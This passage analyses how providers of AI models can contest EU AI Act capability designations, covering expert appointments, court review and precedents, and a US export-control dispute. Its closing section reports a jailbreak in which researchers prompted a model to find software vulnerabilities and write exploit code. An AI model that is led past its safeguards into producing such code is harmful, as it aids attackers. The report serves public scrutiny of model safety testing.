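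Companies that submit documents must identify their business secrets, and the Commission can require an explanation for each one and a redacted version. If a company doesn't cooperate, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission intends to disclose information against a company's wishes, the company has one week to object. The Commission can then order disclosure in a reasoned decision, which takes effect at least a week later.

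CCIA Europe considered these protections too weak. It wanted third parties to have access only on a need-to-know basis, and more time to object when many documents are in dispute. That would suit the developers of the leading models, whose data the Commission uses for comparison, but a provider trying to show that its model trails theirs needs wider and faster access to that data. The final text keeps the system of outside advisers, which is the better compromise. The Commission could also use this system in disputes about status, although the regulation does not require it.

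### The scientific panel's internal documents

Excluding the scientific panel's internal documents could deprive a provider of useful evidence. Suppose the panel adopts a qualified alert by 31 votes to 29. The alert contains the majority's reasons and the relevant facts. The provider would also like to know why 29 experts disagreed, or whether an early draft described the model as far behind the frontier, but it has no right to see the notes and messages that would show this.

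The exclusion is meant to protect the experts' deliberations, since they may be less willing to voice doubts or change their minds if they expect a company's lawyers to read every draft. This reason doesn't apply to measurements. If a panel member ran a test, the log records what the model did, not how the panel reached its view. A provider should therefore ask for the test results separately and argue that they are evidence. This matters most if the Commission made the provider switch off its own logging during the evaluation.

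The wording permits that argument. Article 8(5) excludes "confidential information, correspondence, and internal documents" of the Commission, the panel and other bodies. However, Article 8(2) requires the Commission to provide every document mentioned in its preliminary findings, after redaction. If the findings cite a panel document, Article 8(2) should prevail, because otherwise the provider could not answer evidence used against it. Recital 4, under which the provider should "always" receive non-confidential versions of such documents, supports this reading.

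A request under the EU's public-access law is unlikely to help while a court case is pending. Edward William Batchelor, a lawyer who represented ByteDance in its challenge to its gatekeeper designation, asked the Commission for its internal communications about that designation. The Commission found 15 documents, including a presentation on rebuttals, and refused to release any. The General Court upheld the refusal in February 2026 in case T-433/24, reasoning that disclosure could weaken the Commission's defence in ByteDance's case, which was still pending when the Commission refused.

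The judgment does not decide what a provider may see in its own file, because Batchelor relied on a law that gives access to the general public, which is separate from a party's right under the Charter. Batchelor argued that the public needed to understand how the Commission handles rebuttals, but the court found this too general to outweigh the protection of the court case. The court did not rule on the Commission's other argument, that disclosure would harm its investigations, so a similar request might have a better chance after all court proceedings have ended.

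### Choosing the experts and objecting to them

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. They must meet the conditions for members of the scientific panel, which Springlex's *Article 68 Scientific panel of independent experts* (2024) lists as expertise in AI, independence from any AI provider, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively.

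The Commission can choose experts in three ways. It can publish a call for applications and use the responses to create a standing list, from which it can later appoint people without another selection. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It can also hire experts through a contracting procedure under the EU's financial rules.

To assess an expert's independence, the Commission considers whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It also considers earlier evaluations the expert did for the Commission, and contracts with the provider concerned or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these connections automatically disqualifies an expert. Each expert must file a declaration of interests.

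Uuk, writing for the Future of Life Institute, found the draft's independence rules weaker than those of comparable EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the last three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare interests from the last five years. A rule about contracts also leaves out other ties, such as research funding, access to computing and seats on advisory boards.

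Still, Uuk did not want strict rules immediately, because few people outside the AI companies know how to evaluate advanced models. Under the proposal, experts could come directly from those companies until August 2028. After that, experts would be excluded if they had a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months. Uuk also proposed a 12-month ban on joining a provider after an appointment, so that experts would not write favourable reports in the hope of a job. The final text added declarations of interest and allowed the Commission to end an appointment, but it does not include the ban on joining a provider.

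CCIA Europe objected that the draft gave providers no formal way to challenge an expert, although a company may know about ties or past lawsuits that the Commission has missed. Providers can now submit reasoned observations if they believe an expert lacks the required expertise, independence or objectivity. But the regulation does not require the Commission to name the expert before testing starts, and an objection does not suspend the test. PPC Land (2026) reports a related complaint from AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, that providers could not contest the terms of access before they had to comply.

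The threshold for removing an expert at a provider's request is very high. The Commission may end the appointment if the provider's observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not meet the conditions. Even then, the word "may" leaves the decision to the Commission. (The regulation refers to observations under paragraph 4, but the right to submit them is in paragraph 5. This looks like a drafting error with no practical effect.)

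Suppose an expert worked as a consultant for a competitor until 14 months before the evaluation, and the provider can prove it with invoices. The provider's objection would probably fail, because the contract ended before the 12-month period began and past work does not unequivocally prove that the expert depends on the competitor now. If the competitor were still paying the expert, the objection should succeed.

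A provider may find it easier to get an expert dismissed if the facts have changed since the appointment. The Commission can also dismiss an expert when a material change puts the expert's independence in "serious doubt", a much lower standard than manifest proof. If the expert starts negotiating a contract with a competitor during the evaluation, for example, the provider should present this as a material change and ask the Commission to use its own power of dismissal.

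A high threshold has some justification, because companies with large legal budgets could otherwise delay evaluations by objecting to every expert, and a small field would soon run out of candidates. But these risks are better reasons for quick decisions and a limit on repeated objections than for requiring near-certain proof. Before testing begins, a serious, documented doubt should be enough to replace an expert, since doing so then causes little disruption.

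CCIA Europe also opposed the direct appointment of panel members and argued that the AI Act does not task the panel with conducting evaluations. That argument is weak, since Article 92 expressly allows the Commission to appoint experts "including from the scientific panel". The association's concern about impartiality is more persuasive. A panel member could draft an alert suggesting a model is at the frontier and then test whether the alert was right. The Commission could avoid this by not appointing the rapporteur or the two contributors to the alert, which would still leave 57 members.

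### Interim measures

The Commission may order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens a fining case. Under Article 5(3) of the regulation, there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects, but the Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding that the provider has infringed the Act.

High capability is not itself an infringement, so what the Commission can do during a dispute about status depends on whether the model is above the compute threshold. If it is, the extra duties apply while the Commission considers a rebuttal. If the provider has neglected those duties because it expects to win, the Commission could make a *prima facie* finding of infringement and block the model before deciding on the rebuttal. If the model is below the threshold, the Commission would normally have to designate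 it first or rely on a breach of some other duty.

CCIA Europe asked the Commission to delete the power. It argued that the AI Act allows such measures only against AI systems and that an implementing regulation cannot extend the Act. It also warned that a ban could affect many products built on the model and might be technically unworkable for open-source models. If the Commission kept the power, the association wanted a right to be heard and evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk.

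Uuk supported the power to impose interim measures because failures in a widely used model can spread quickly to other companies and their users. The draft allowed these measures only before proceedings open, a limit Uuk considered arbitrary because investigations may take a long time. The Future of Life Institute also wanted the text to state explicitly that the power covers models already on the market. The final version included neither change.

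CCIA Europe's main objection deserves to be taken seriously. The Commission can answer that the Act already allows it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and that Article 5(3) only lets it act sooner. But acting sooner and on weaker evidence is a substantial addition, and the regulation's legal basis covers evaluations and fining procedures. The missing right to be heard is less of a problem than it appears, because an interim measure is clearly an enforcement decision, so Article 94 should give the provider at least a prompt hearing and review afterwards. That review is especially important because Article 5(3) sets no maximum duration for a measure.

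### What outsiders can learn and contribute

Uuk asked the Commission to publish a summary of its findings after each evaluation, leaving out trade secrets. Uuk argued that journalists, civil society and the European Parliament could not properly oversee the Commission's enforcement without these summaries. The Future of Life Institute also wanted researchers, civil society groups and affected companies to be able to submit evidence during proceedings, as third parties can in competition cases.

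The final regulation contains neither proposal. But if a company that builds on a model complains about the model's provider, the regulation lets the company comment before the Commission closes the resulting case. Uuk had asked for explicit protection of the complainant's identity, because the provider could retaliate by raising prices or cutting off access. The regulation has no specific rule on this, though its general protection of confidential information might cover a complainant's name.

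The regulation doesn't stop the Commission from publishing more than it has to. The Commission published a version of its decision to designate ByteDance under the Digital Markets Act, and it could do the same for AI models. A redacted decision that named the benchmarks, the comparison models and the main test conditions would let outside researchers check the reasoning without seeing the file.

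## Challenging the decision in the EU courts

A provider that loses before the Commission can ask the EU's General Court, which examines both facts and law, to annul the decision. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law. Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows annulment if an institution lacked the power to act, broke an essential procedural rule, infringed EU law or misused its powers. Most disputes about capability tests would concern an infringement of EU law, because the Commission misapplies the AI Act if it relies on a bad test.

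### Acts that a provider can challenge

The EU courts can annul an act only if it has binding effects that change someone's legal position. The Court of Justice applied this rule in 1981, when IBM challenged a statement of objections, the document in which the Commission sets out its case in competition proceedings. The court dismissed the action because the document was only a step towards a decision, and IBM could raise the same complaints against the decision itself.

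| Act | Open to annulment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection of a rebuttal | Yes | The provider keeps the status and its duties |
| Designation | Yes | The duties begin with it |
| Refusal to reassess | Probably, if the request contained new facts | The Commission may argue that it only confirmed the designation |
| Qualified alert | Hardly ever | It expresses a suspicion, and the Commission can ignore it |
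| Draft decision letter | No | It only prepares a decision |
| The Commission's guidelines | Probably not | They do not bind providers |

The EU courts don't let a company revive an expired deadline by asking for the same decision again. They dismiss actions against a refusal that merely confirms an earlier decision, but will hear an action if the request contained substantial new facts. Article 52(5) already requires new reasons, so a company whose request meets that requirement can usually challenge a refusal. Winning would be harder, because the Commission can choose whether to reassess, and a court would mainly check that it considered the reasons and gave a plausible answer.

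If the Commission relies on a faulty alert when it designates a model, the provider can raise the alert's faults in its court action against the designation.

The Commission has no deadline for answering a rebuttal, so there may be no decision to challenge. Under Article 265 of the Treaty, the provider can formally call on the Commission to act. If the Commission has not taken a position within two months, the provider has another two months to sue for failure to act. If the provider wins, the Commission must answer the rebuttal, but it may well reject it.

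### Who can sue, and by when

The provider can sue because the decision is addressed to it. Member states and the main EU institutions can sue without showing that the decision affects them. Anyone else must show that the decision concerns them directly and individually, which is very difficult. A start-up that built its product on a designated model would probably fail this test, since it is in the same position as every other customer.

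A competitor has a slightly better chance. Opera's action against the decision not to designate Microsoft's Edge browser reached judgment, though Opera lost. A laboratory that wanted to challenge the Commission's acceptance of a rival's rebuttal would first have to find out about it, and the Commission does not have to publish such decisions.

The time limit for suing is two months from notification, and the courts apply it strictly. Their procedural rules add ten days for distance, wherever the applicant is based. In the Heron example, the Commission notified the developer of the designation on 3 April 2028. The two months end on 3 June, so the developer can sue until 13 June.

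### The effect of annulment

An annulled decision counts as if it had never existed, and the Commission must comply with the judgment. If the General Court annuls Heron's designation, the developer is treated as never having had systemic-risk duties under it. But the Commission can run a better test and designate the model again, and the duties then begin with the new decision.

A provider whose model is above the compute threshold gains less from an annulment. The model has its status because of the presumption, and the Commission's rejection of the rebuttal left that status in place. If a court annuls the rejection, the rebuttal is pending again and the duties continue until the Commission accepts it, which the court cannot order it to do. The Commission might have little choice if the court settles a disputed point of law. If the court only faults its reasoning, the Commission can reject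 the rebuttal again with better reasons.

### Attacking the threshold

A provider can also argue that the rule behind the decision is unlawful. Article 277 of the Treaty allows this objection of illegality even if the deadline for challenging the rule directly has passed. The main exception is for a company that clearly could have brought a direct challenge in time but did not. If the objection succeeds, the court does not apply the rule in that case.

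Two online shops have challenged their designations under the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms and search engines. The Act imposes extra duties on designated services, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These designations now affect AI companies too, since the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

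The German fashion retailer Zalando had published a figure of 83.341 million users. It sells its own goods and also hosts other sellers, and only the hosting makes it an online platform. Because other sellers accounted for 37% of the value of its sales, Zalando counted 37% of its users, or 30.836 million, and concluded that it was below the threshold. The Commission counted all 83.341 million and designated the company in April 2023.

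In September 2025 the General Court sided with the Commission. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's digest of the judgment, people count as users even if they have only seen other sellers' information. Zalando showed its own products and other sellers' products on the same pages and couldn't tell which visitors had seen which. The Commission could therefore presume that all 83 million had seen other sellers' offers. A model provider could face a similar argument if its compute records are too poor to separate operations that count towards the threshold from those that don't. It would then struggle to object to the Commission counting them all.

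Zalando also objected that the threshold is based only on the number of users, not on how risky a platform is. The court answered that individual assessments would be slow and costly, and would delay the duties. It found the threshold not manifestly inappropriate. Zalando's careful selection of sellers made no difference, because the company could change its policy later while keeping its audience. This reasoning would also help the Commission defend its position that safeguards do not remove a model's systemic-risk status.

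Amazon brought a broader challenge, arguing that the threshold infringed several fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business, the right to property and equal treatment. The General Court dismissed the action on 19 November 2025. It accepted that the duties interfere with Amazon's business but considered the interference justified because the legislature could reasonably regard very large marketplaces as a source of systemic risk.

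An attack on the 10^25 threshold would probably fail for the same reasons. Compute is easy to count, and the AI Act's threshold is milder than the one Zalando and Amazon attacked, because it creates only a presumption that a provider can rebut. The provider's best argument would be that the threshold is out of date, but courts are reluctant to declare a law invalid on the ground that technology has changed, especially when the law contains a procedure for updating it. The provider would do better to argue that the threshold's age is a reason to give the presumption little weight in its own case.

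Neither judgment gives much support to unpublished benchmarks. Zalando and Amazon were challenging a number set in the legislation, so they could work out for themselves whether they exceeded it. A provider can't do that if the Commission hasn't published the passing score. The Commission could answer that a designation under Annex XIII creates duties only from the day it informs the provider, so nobody breaches them unknowingly. That is a fair answer about past conduct, but it doesn't help a company that wants to know, before spending a few hundred million euros on training, whether its next model will qualify.

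### Methods that the Commission adopts informally

The Commission charges large platforms for the cost of supervising them, based on their user numbers. For the 2023 fee, it did not trust the companies' own figures to be comparable, so it estimated all the user numbers with a common method that relied on data from outside firms. It attached the method to each company's fee decision, and Meta and TikTok sued.

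The General Court annulled the decisions on 10 September 2025, according to the press release *Digital Services Act* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025). The court did not object to a common method for counting users, and thought the Commission had good reason to want one, but found that the Commission had adopted it in the wrong form. The Digital Services Act requires the Commission to set out the detailed method for calculating the fees in a delegated act, which the European Parliament and the Council (the body of national ministers) can block. The existing delegated act only named three possible sources of user numbers. Since a fee cannot be calculated without counting users, the court considered the counting method an essential element that also belonged in the delegated act. By putting it in an annex to individual decisions, the Commission had avoided scrutiny by the Parliament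 and the Council.

The companies gained little financially. The court saw no error in their obligation to pay, so it kept the annulled decisions in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, to give the Commission time to adopt the method properly. Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) quotes one reaction that the ruling required only "a formal correction".

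Suppose the Commission applied the combined benchmark score proposed by Hobbhahn and colleagues, with their threshold of 0.99, to every model below the compute threshold, but set out both only in each designation decision. A provider could argue that this repeats the mistake in the Meta and TikTok cases. Article 51(3) of the AI Act provides for delegated acts to supplement benchmarks and indicators, and a fixed test with a fixed passing score looks very much like such a supplement. Publishing the method on a website would not fix this, because Meta and TikTok won even though they could read the method in their own decisions.

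The Commission could reasonably reply that the fee rules required it to put a detailed method in a delegated act, while the AI Act provides for delegated acts on benchmarks "when necessary" and otherwise lets it use appropriate technical tools. Annex XIII also lists benchmarks as one criterion among several. If the Commission runs some tests on one model and weighs the results with the other criteria, it is using the tests as evidence and does not need a delegated act to do so.

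The outcome would therefore depend on how mechanically the Commission uses the score. A designation that cites a score of 1.06 as one of several signs of capability would probably survive the objection. Five designations that were each decided by whether the model exceeded 0.99 would be much more vulnerable. A provider facing the first of these might not see the pattern, which is another reason for the Commission to publish redacted decisions.

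A court that annulled such a designation might also keep its effects in place temporarily, as in the Meta and TikTok fee cases. The provider should oppose this, because Meta and TikTok owed a fee under any lawful method, whereas without a lawful test nobody knows whether the model should be designated at all.

### How closely courts examine technical findings

EU judges leave complex scientific and technical assessments to the responsible institution. They look for a manifest error, a misuse of powers or a clear overstepping of the institution's discretion, and do not decide which of two experts is right. Over the years, the courts have made this standard more demanding than it sounds by asking how the institution reached its conclusion.

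In 1991 the Court of Justice declared invalid a Commission decision that a Philips electron microscope was equivalent to a Japanese one. The Technical University of Munich had imported the Japanese microscope and wanted an exemption from customs duty, which was unavailable if European industry made an instrument of equivalent scientific value. The Commission had followed the view of a group of experts. The court held that an institution with broad discretion must examine all the relevant aspects carefully and impartially, hear the person concerned and give adequate reasons. The experts had lacked the necessary knowledge of the fields in which the university would use the microscope, and the university had been given no chance to explain its needs to them.

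In the Pfizer case of 2002, the General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, upheld the Council's ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although the EU's own scientific committee had not found an immediate risk to people. It held that institutions may act before the science is settled, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. They may also depart from their experts' opinion if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality. The Commission could likewise designate a model that most of the scientific panel considered ordinary, but it would need to explain what the panel had missed.

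The most quoted version of the test comes from the Tetra Laval judgment of 2005. The Commission had blocked a maker of drinks cartons from buying a maker of bottling machines because of how it expected the merged company to behave. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment of that decision and said that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes all the information needed to assess a complex situation, and whether it can support the conclusion.

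Courts apply this restraint only to technical assessments. A court decides for itself what the law means, including whether "match" in Article 3(64) allows a margin, whether a model must match the leaders in every field, and whether high-impact capabilities are enough without a separate finding of systemic risk. A provider with a strong argument on one of these points should probably lead with it.

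### The titanium dioxide litigation

The clearest recent example of this kind of review concerns titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint, medicines, food and toys. In May 2016 the French food and environmental safety agency proposed that the EU classify it as a substance presumed to cause cancer when inhaled. In September 2017 the risk assessment committee of the European Chemicals Agency agreed by consensus on a lower category, suspected carcinogen. Based on that opinion, the Commission adopted a regulation, dated October 2019 and published in February 2020, that gave that classification to titanium dioxide powders containing at least 1% of particles no wider than 10 micrometres.

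Manufacturers, importers, suppliers and users of the pigment sued the Commission. Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Sweden, the Chemicals Agency, the European Parliament and the Council intervened in its support (General Court, *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission*, 2022).

The dispute centred on one experiment, the Heinrich study, in which rats that inhaled the powder developed lung tumours. Lungs normally clear themselves of dust, but they can't if they contain too much of it. Any tumours may then be due to the overload, which makes them weak evidence about the substance. The committee had to decide whether the rats' lungs were so overloaded that the study was unreliable. It calculated the volume of the dust from its mass, using the standard density of individual titanium dioxide particles, and concluded that the overload was acceptable.

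But very small particles clump together with empty space between them, so they take up more room than they would if packed solid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lung contains 40 milligrams of dust and that the study is unreliable if the dust fills more than 15 cubic millimetres. At a density of 4 milligrams per cubic millimetre, the dust fills 40 / 4 = 10 cubic millimetres, and the study is reliable. If clumping reduces the density to 1.6, the same dust fills 40 / 1.6 = 25 cubic millimetres, and the study is unreliable.

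In November 2022 the General Court annulled the classification on two grounds, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022). The Commission had made a manifest error in assessing the reliability of the study. It had also ignored the requirement that a substance be intrinsically capable of causing cancer, even though the harm came from the quantity of particles in the lungs.

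France and the Commission appealed. They argued that the committee had weighed all the available evidence, so the study had not been decisive, and that the General Court had replaced the committee's scientific judgment with its own. In February 2025 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta recommended overturning the annulment, according to Mondaq's *Titanium dioxide*. In her view, the General Court had simply disagreed with how the committee assessed the relevant factors.

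On 1 August 2025, the Court of Justice agreed that the General Court had gone too far. Judges could not decide whether the committee's density value was appropriate, because that was a scientific question. The court still upheld the annulment because the committee had not taken all the relevant factors into account (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification*, 2025). The committee had never examined how clumping might affect its calculation. The Court of Justice also rejected the argument about weighing all the evidence. An authority can consider all of it and still give one study decisive weight, as the law firm ALTIUS notes in *Titanium dioxide*. The judges did not need to rule on the dispute about intrinsic properties.

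In *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification*, the consumer organisation foodwatch called the ruling contradictory and warned that it could encourage industry to challenge other classifications. The criticism has some force, because a judge who says the committee should have considered clumping must first accept that clumping matters, which is itself a scientific view. The distinction between ignoring a factor and assessing it badly is therefore less clear than the court suggested. It is still workable, at least in this case, because a judge doesn't need training in toxicology to understand that loosely packed particles take up more room.

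The classification still applied to the manufacturers during the appeal, because the General Court's annulment of a regulation takes effect only once the time for an appeal has expired or the Court of Justice has dismissed the appeal. A designation under the AI Act is an individual decision, so its annulment would take effect immediately.

### A flawed capability test in court

The number of attempts or the choice of tools in a capability test is much like the density value in the rat study. The tester has to choose it, the choice changes the result, and experts can disagree about it. In the invented dispute, the Commission measures 77% with code execution and several attempts, and designates the model because the best competitor scores 80%. The provider could make several complaints.

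| Complaint | What a court would ask | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| The grader marked correct answers from the leading model as wrong | Is the evidence accurate? | Good, if the logs prove it |
| Repeat runs with the same settings average 66% | Is the evidence reliable? | Good, unless the Commission can explain the difference |
| The competitor's 80% comes from a test without code execution | Did the Commission consider all the relevant factors? | Very good |
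| A 16-point gap under equal conditions is not a "match" | What does the Act mean by a match? | Open, since no court has interpreted the word |
| Three attempts would have been fairer than ten | Which method is better? | Poor |

The third complaint is closest to the pigment case. The judges would only have to notice that the Commission compared scores from two different tests without asking whether the difference between the tests mattered. They would not have to decide how a programming benchmark should work. The difference mattered a great deal, since the competitor scores 93% under equal conditions.

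The last complaint asks the judges to do what the Court of Justice said the General Court should not have done. A provider can sometimes argue instead that the Commission ignored a relevant factor. For example, Epoch AI found that the choice of agent software has an especially large effect on weaker models. If the Commission used elaborate software and never considered that this might narrow the gap between weaker and stronger models, the provider can point to that omission without asking the court to pick the right software.

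The provider should raise the point in its comments on the draft decision, with the test data attached. If the Commission doesn't address it, the provider can easily prove the omission. If the Commission examines the point and gives a plausible answer, the provider will at least have a real response, but it will probably lose in court, even if most specialists would have answered differently.

Waiting until the court case to produce evidence is risky. In competition cases, companies can put new evidence before the General Court. ByteDance relied on three judgments allowing this in its gatekeeper appeal, but Advocate General Biondi thought they did not help a company that had to submit its rebuttal with its notification, according to Schrepel. If the Court of Justice agrees, a model provider could also be restricted from introducing new evidence in court. There should be an exception for evidence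 of faults in the Commission's test, because a provider cannot respond to a test it has not seen.

The pigment case also shows that the Commission is answerable for mistakes in the expert advice it relies on. The committee made the omission, but the court annulled the Commission's regulation because of it. If an outside evaluator hired by the AI Office makes a similar mistake and the Commission relies on the report, the provider can challenge the designation on that ground.

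### Errors that do not change the outcome

A court does not annul a decision for every mistake. In ByteDance's case, the General Court found that the Commission had made some errors in assessing the company's arguments, such as dismissing its low EU turnover. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, these errors had "no bearing" on the lawfulness of the decision, since the arguments would not have rebutted the presumptions anyway. In the pigment case, by contrast, the classification depended on the study that the committee had misjudged.

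Whether an error could change the outcome often depends on how far the model's score is above the threshold. Discounting eight memorised answers would be enough to bring the borderline model, which scored 1.06, below the threshold, but would make no legal difference for a model that scored 2.0. A provider that finds a fault should therefore recalculate the result without it and show the court that the outcome could change.

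The Commission can try to protect a designation by relying on several grounds. Suppose it finds that a model matches the most capable models and that its 14,000 business users give it an equivalent impact. If each finding would be enough alone, a mistake in the capability test is harmless because the designation can still rest on the number of users. This works less well if the Commission makes only one overall assessment of the Annex XIII criteria, because nobody can then tell how much weight the test score had. Judges are not allowed to make technical assessments themselves, so they should not guess what the Commission would have decided without the score. The provider's position is strongest when the Commission has described the test result as particularly important in its decision.

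A provider that challenges the decision over a procedural mistake, such as a withheld document, has to show that it could have defended itself better without the mistake, but does not have to prove that it would have won. A withheld test log would normally meet this condition if it contained the number of attempts, but not if the provider already knew that number from another document.

### Full review of fines

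The courts have fuller power over fines and can replace the Commission's figure with their own. Suppose the Commission fines a company EUR 12 million for failing to notify a model and neglecting its security. If the judges decide that the company made an honest mistake in estimating compute and was not negligent, they can remove the part of the fine for failing to notify and set the total at EUR 5 million without sending the case back to the Commission.

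A provider should not save its arguments about status for an action against a fine, because a designation becomes final if the provider misses the deadline for challenging it. Article 277 doesn't help, since it covers only general rules and a designation is not one. The provider can then dispute the alleged breaches and the amount of the fine, but not the status. If the model has the status only because of its compute, and the Commission has never made a decision about that status, the provider could still dispute it for the first time in the action against the fine.

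### Suspending the duties during a case

Suing does not suspend the decision. Under Articles 278 and 279 of the Treaty, the court can order a suspension or other interim measures, but rarely does. According to Wolters Kluwer's *TikTok Raises the Ante Before the General Court*, an applicant must show that the action does not look unfounded at first sight and that the measure is urgent, meaning that the applicant would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. The court also weighs the applicant's interests against the public interest.

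ByteDance asked the General Court to suspend its whole gatekeeper designation, arguing in particular that the new duties could force it to reveal how TikTok profiles its users, which competitors could exploit. The Court's President dismissed the request on 9 February 2024 because ByteDance had not shown that disclosure was a real risk or that it would cause serious and irreparable harm. Wolters Kluwer had predicted that the all-or-nothing request would fail, and suggested that a request to suspend one especially harmful duty would have been more promising.

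Amazon had taken that narrower approach. In September 2023 it persuaded the President of the General Court to suspend its duty to publish a searchable archive of its advertisements, but the Vice-President of the Court of Justice reversed the order in March 2024. The Vice-President accepted that Amazon's arguments had some substance and that it might suffer serious harm, but found that a delay of possibly several years would undermine the purpose of the law and that this public interest outweighed Amazon's interests.

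Most of the costs of systemic-risk status are financial, and courts generally consider financial losses reparable unless they threaten to put a company out of business before the judgment. The EUR 20 million in the earlier example might justify a suspension for a start-up without wealthy owners, but hardly for anyone else. A provider would have a stronger case for suspending an order to hand over model weights, because a leak can't be undone, but it would have to show why the Commission's security measures were inadequate. Even then, a judge would have to weigh the harm to one company against the danger from a model that may be among the most capable in the world. A model provider will probably find this condition harder to meet than Amazon did.

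### The length of a case and the life of a model

| Case | Decision challenged | General Court judgment | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, gatekeeper designation | September 2023 | July 2024 | 10 months |
| Meta and TikTok, supervisory fees | November 2023 | September 2025 | 21 months |
| Zalando, platform designation | April 2023 | September 2025 | 28 months |
| Amazon, platform designation | April 2023 | November 2025 | 31 months |
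| Titanium dioxide | February 2020 (publication) | November 2022 | 33 months |

Appeals take much longer. The Court of Justice ruled on titanium dioxide more than five years after the regulation was published. ByteDance appealed on 26 September 2024 (Pingen 2024, *DMA*) and was still waiting for a judgment in early December 2026, 39 months after its designation.

ByteDance's first judgment came quickly because the General Court of the European Union agreed to an expedited procedure. In return, the company submitted a shorter application and gave up some of its arguments, according to the judgment. This procedure suits a provider with one clear legal point, such as the meaning of "match", better than one whose case depends on thousands of pages of test logs.

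If Heron's developer sued over the April 2028 designation, a case as fast as ByteDance's would end in February 2029. At the pace of the Zalando and Amazon cases, the judgment would come between August and November 2030. Within 14 months of its release, GPT-4o had become a reference model that researchers considered out of date. By 2030, the developer may have stopped selling Heron.

A late victory still removes the basis for fines over the systemic-risk duties, and the court's reading of the Act applies to the developer's next model. A case can continue after the designation ends. The General Court annulled the designation of Facebook Marketplace a year after the Commission had withdrawn it.

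A challenge has some chance of success. Schrepel (2025), in *Mapping Reversals*, found that the EU courts had at least partly overturned 27.47% of the competition decisions that reached them from Margrethe Vestager's tenure as commissioner, which ended in 2024. This figure is only a rough guide, because companies choose which decisions to fight, a partial win may change little, and no court has yet ruled on the status of an AI model.

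A court judges a decision on the facts at the time the Commission made it, so it would ignore better models that appeared during the case. Heron's developer should therefore sue by 13 June over what was wrong with the test in April, and take the new scores to the Commission in October.

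## Contesting a capability finding in the United States

No US federal law gives the most capable AI models a special legal status, so a company cannot file a rebuttal or request a reassessment. In 2026 the government relied on a voluntary testing programme, an export-control order and private requests to companies. The order led Anthropic to take its two most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days, and the dispute ended through negotiation rather than a court ruling.

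### The executive order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, comes closest to the EU's idea of designation. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Developers may request a decision while a model is still in development, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners.

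The order attaches no duties to this label, rules out mandatory licensing under its section on frontier models, and creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A developer that disagreed with the NSA could not appeal under the order. A judge would probably dismiss a lawsuit too, because a label without legal consequences is hard to challenge. The developer might not know how the NSA tested its model, since the agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate".

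The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, and calls it voluntary "in name only". In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that the public still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

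### The export order and the evidence behind it

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. The US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. A person close to the company told Reuters the government had also approved the launch, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

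Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter, quoted in NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), meant the company now needed a licence to export either model to any destination or make it available to any "foreign person". That included foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time to comply at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

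Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no specific details and that the government had presented its technical evidence only verbally.

The evidence concerned a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that this made a cyber weapon operable. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks also said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. An unnamed official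 blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration.

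If these results are right, the Amazon report did not show that Fable 5 gave attackers anything new. But they do not establish how dangerous the jailbreak was, because the same technique might have worked on harder tasks that only the Mythos model can do. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model. Testers would have to try the technique on such tasks to find out. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and outsiders could not check it without the Amazon report.

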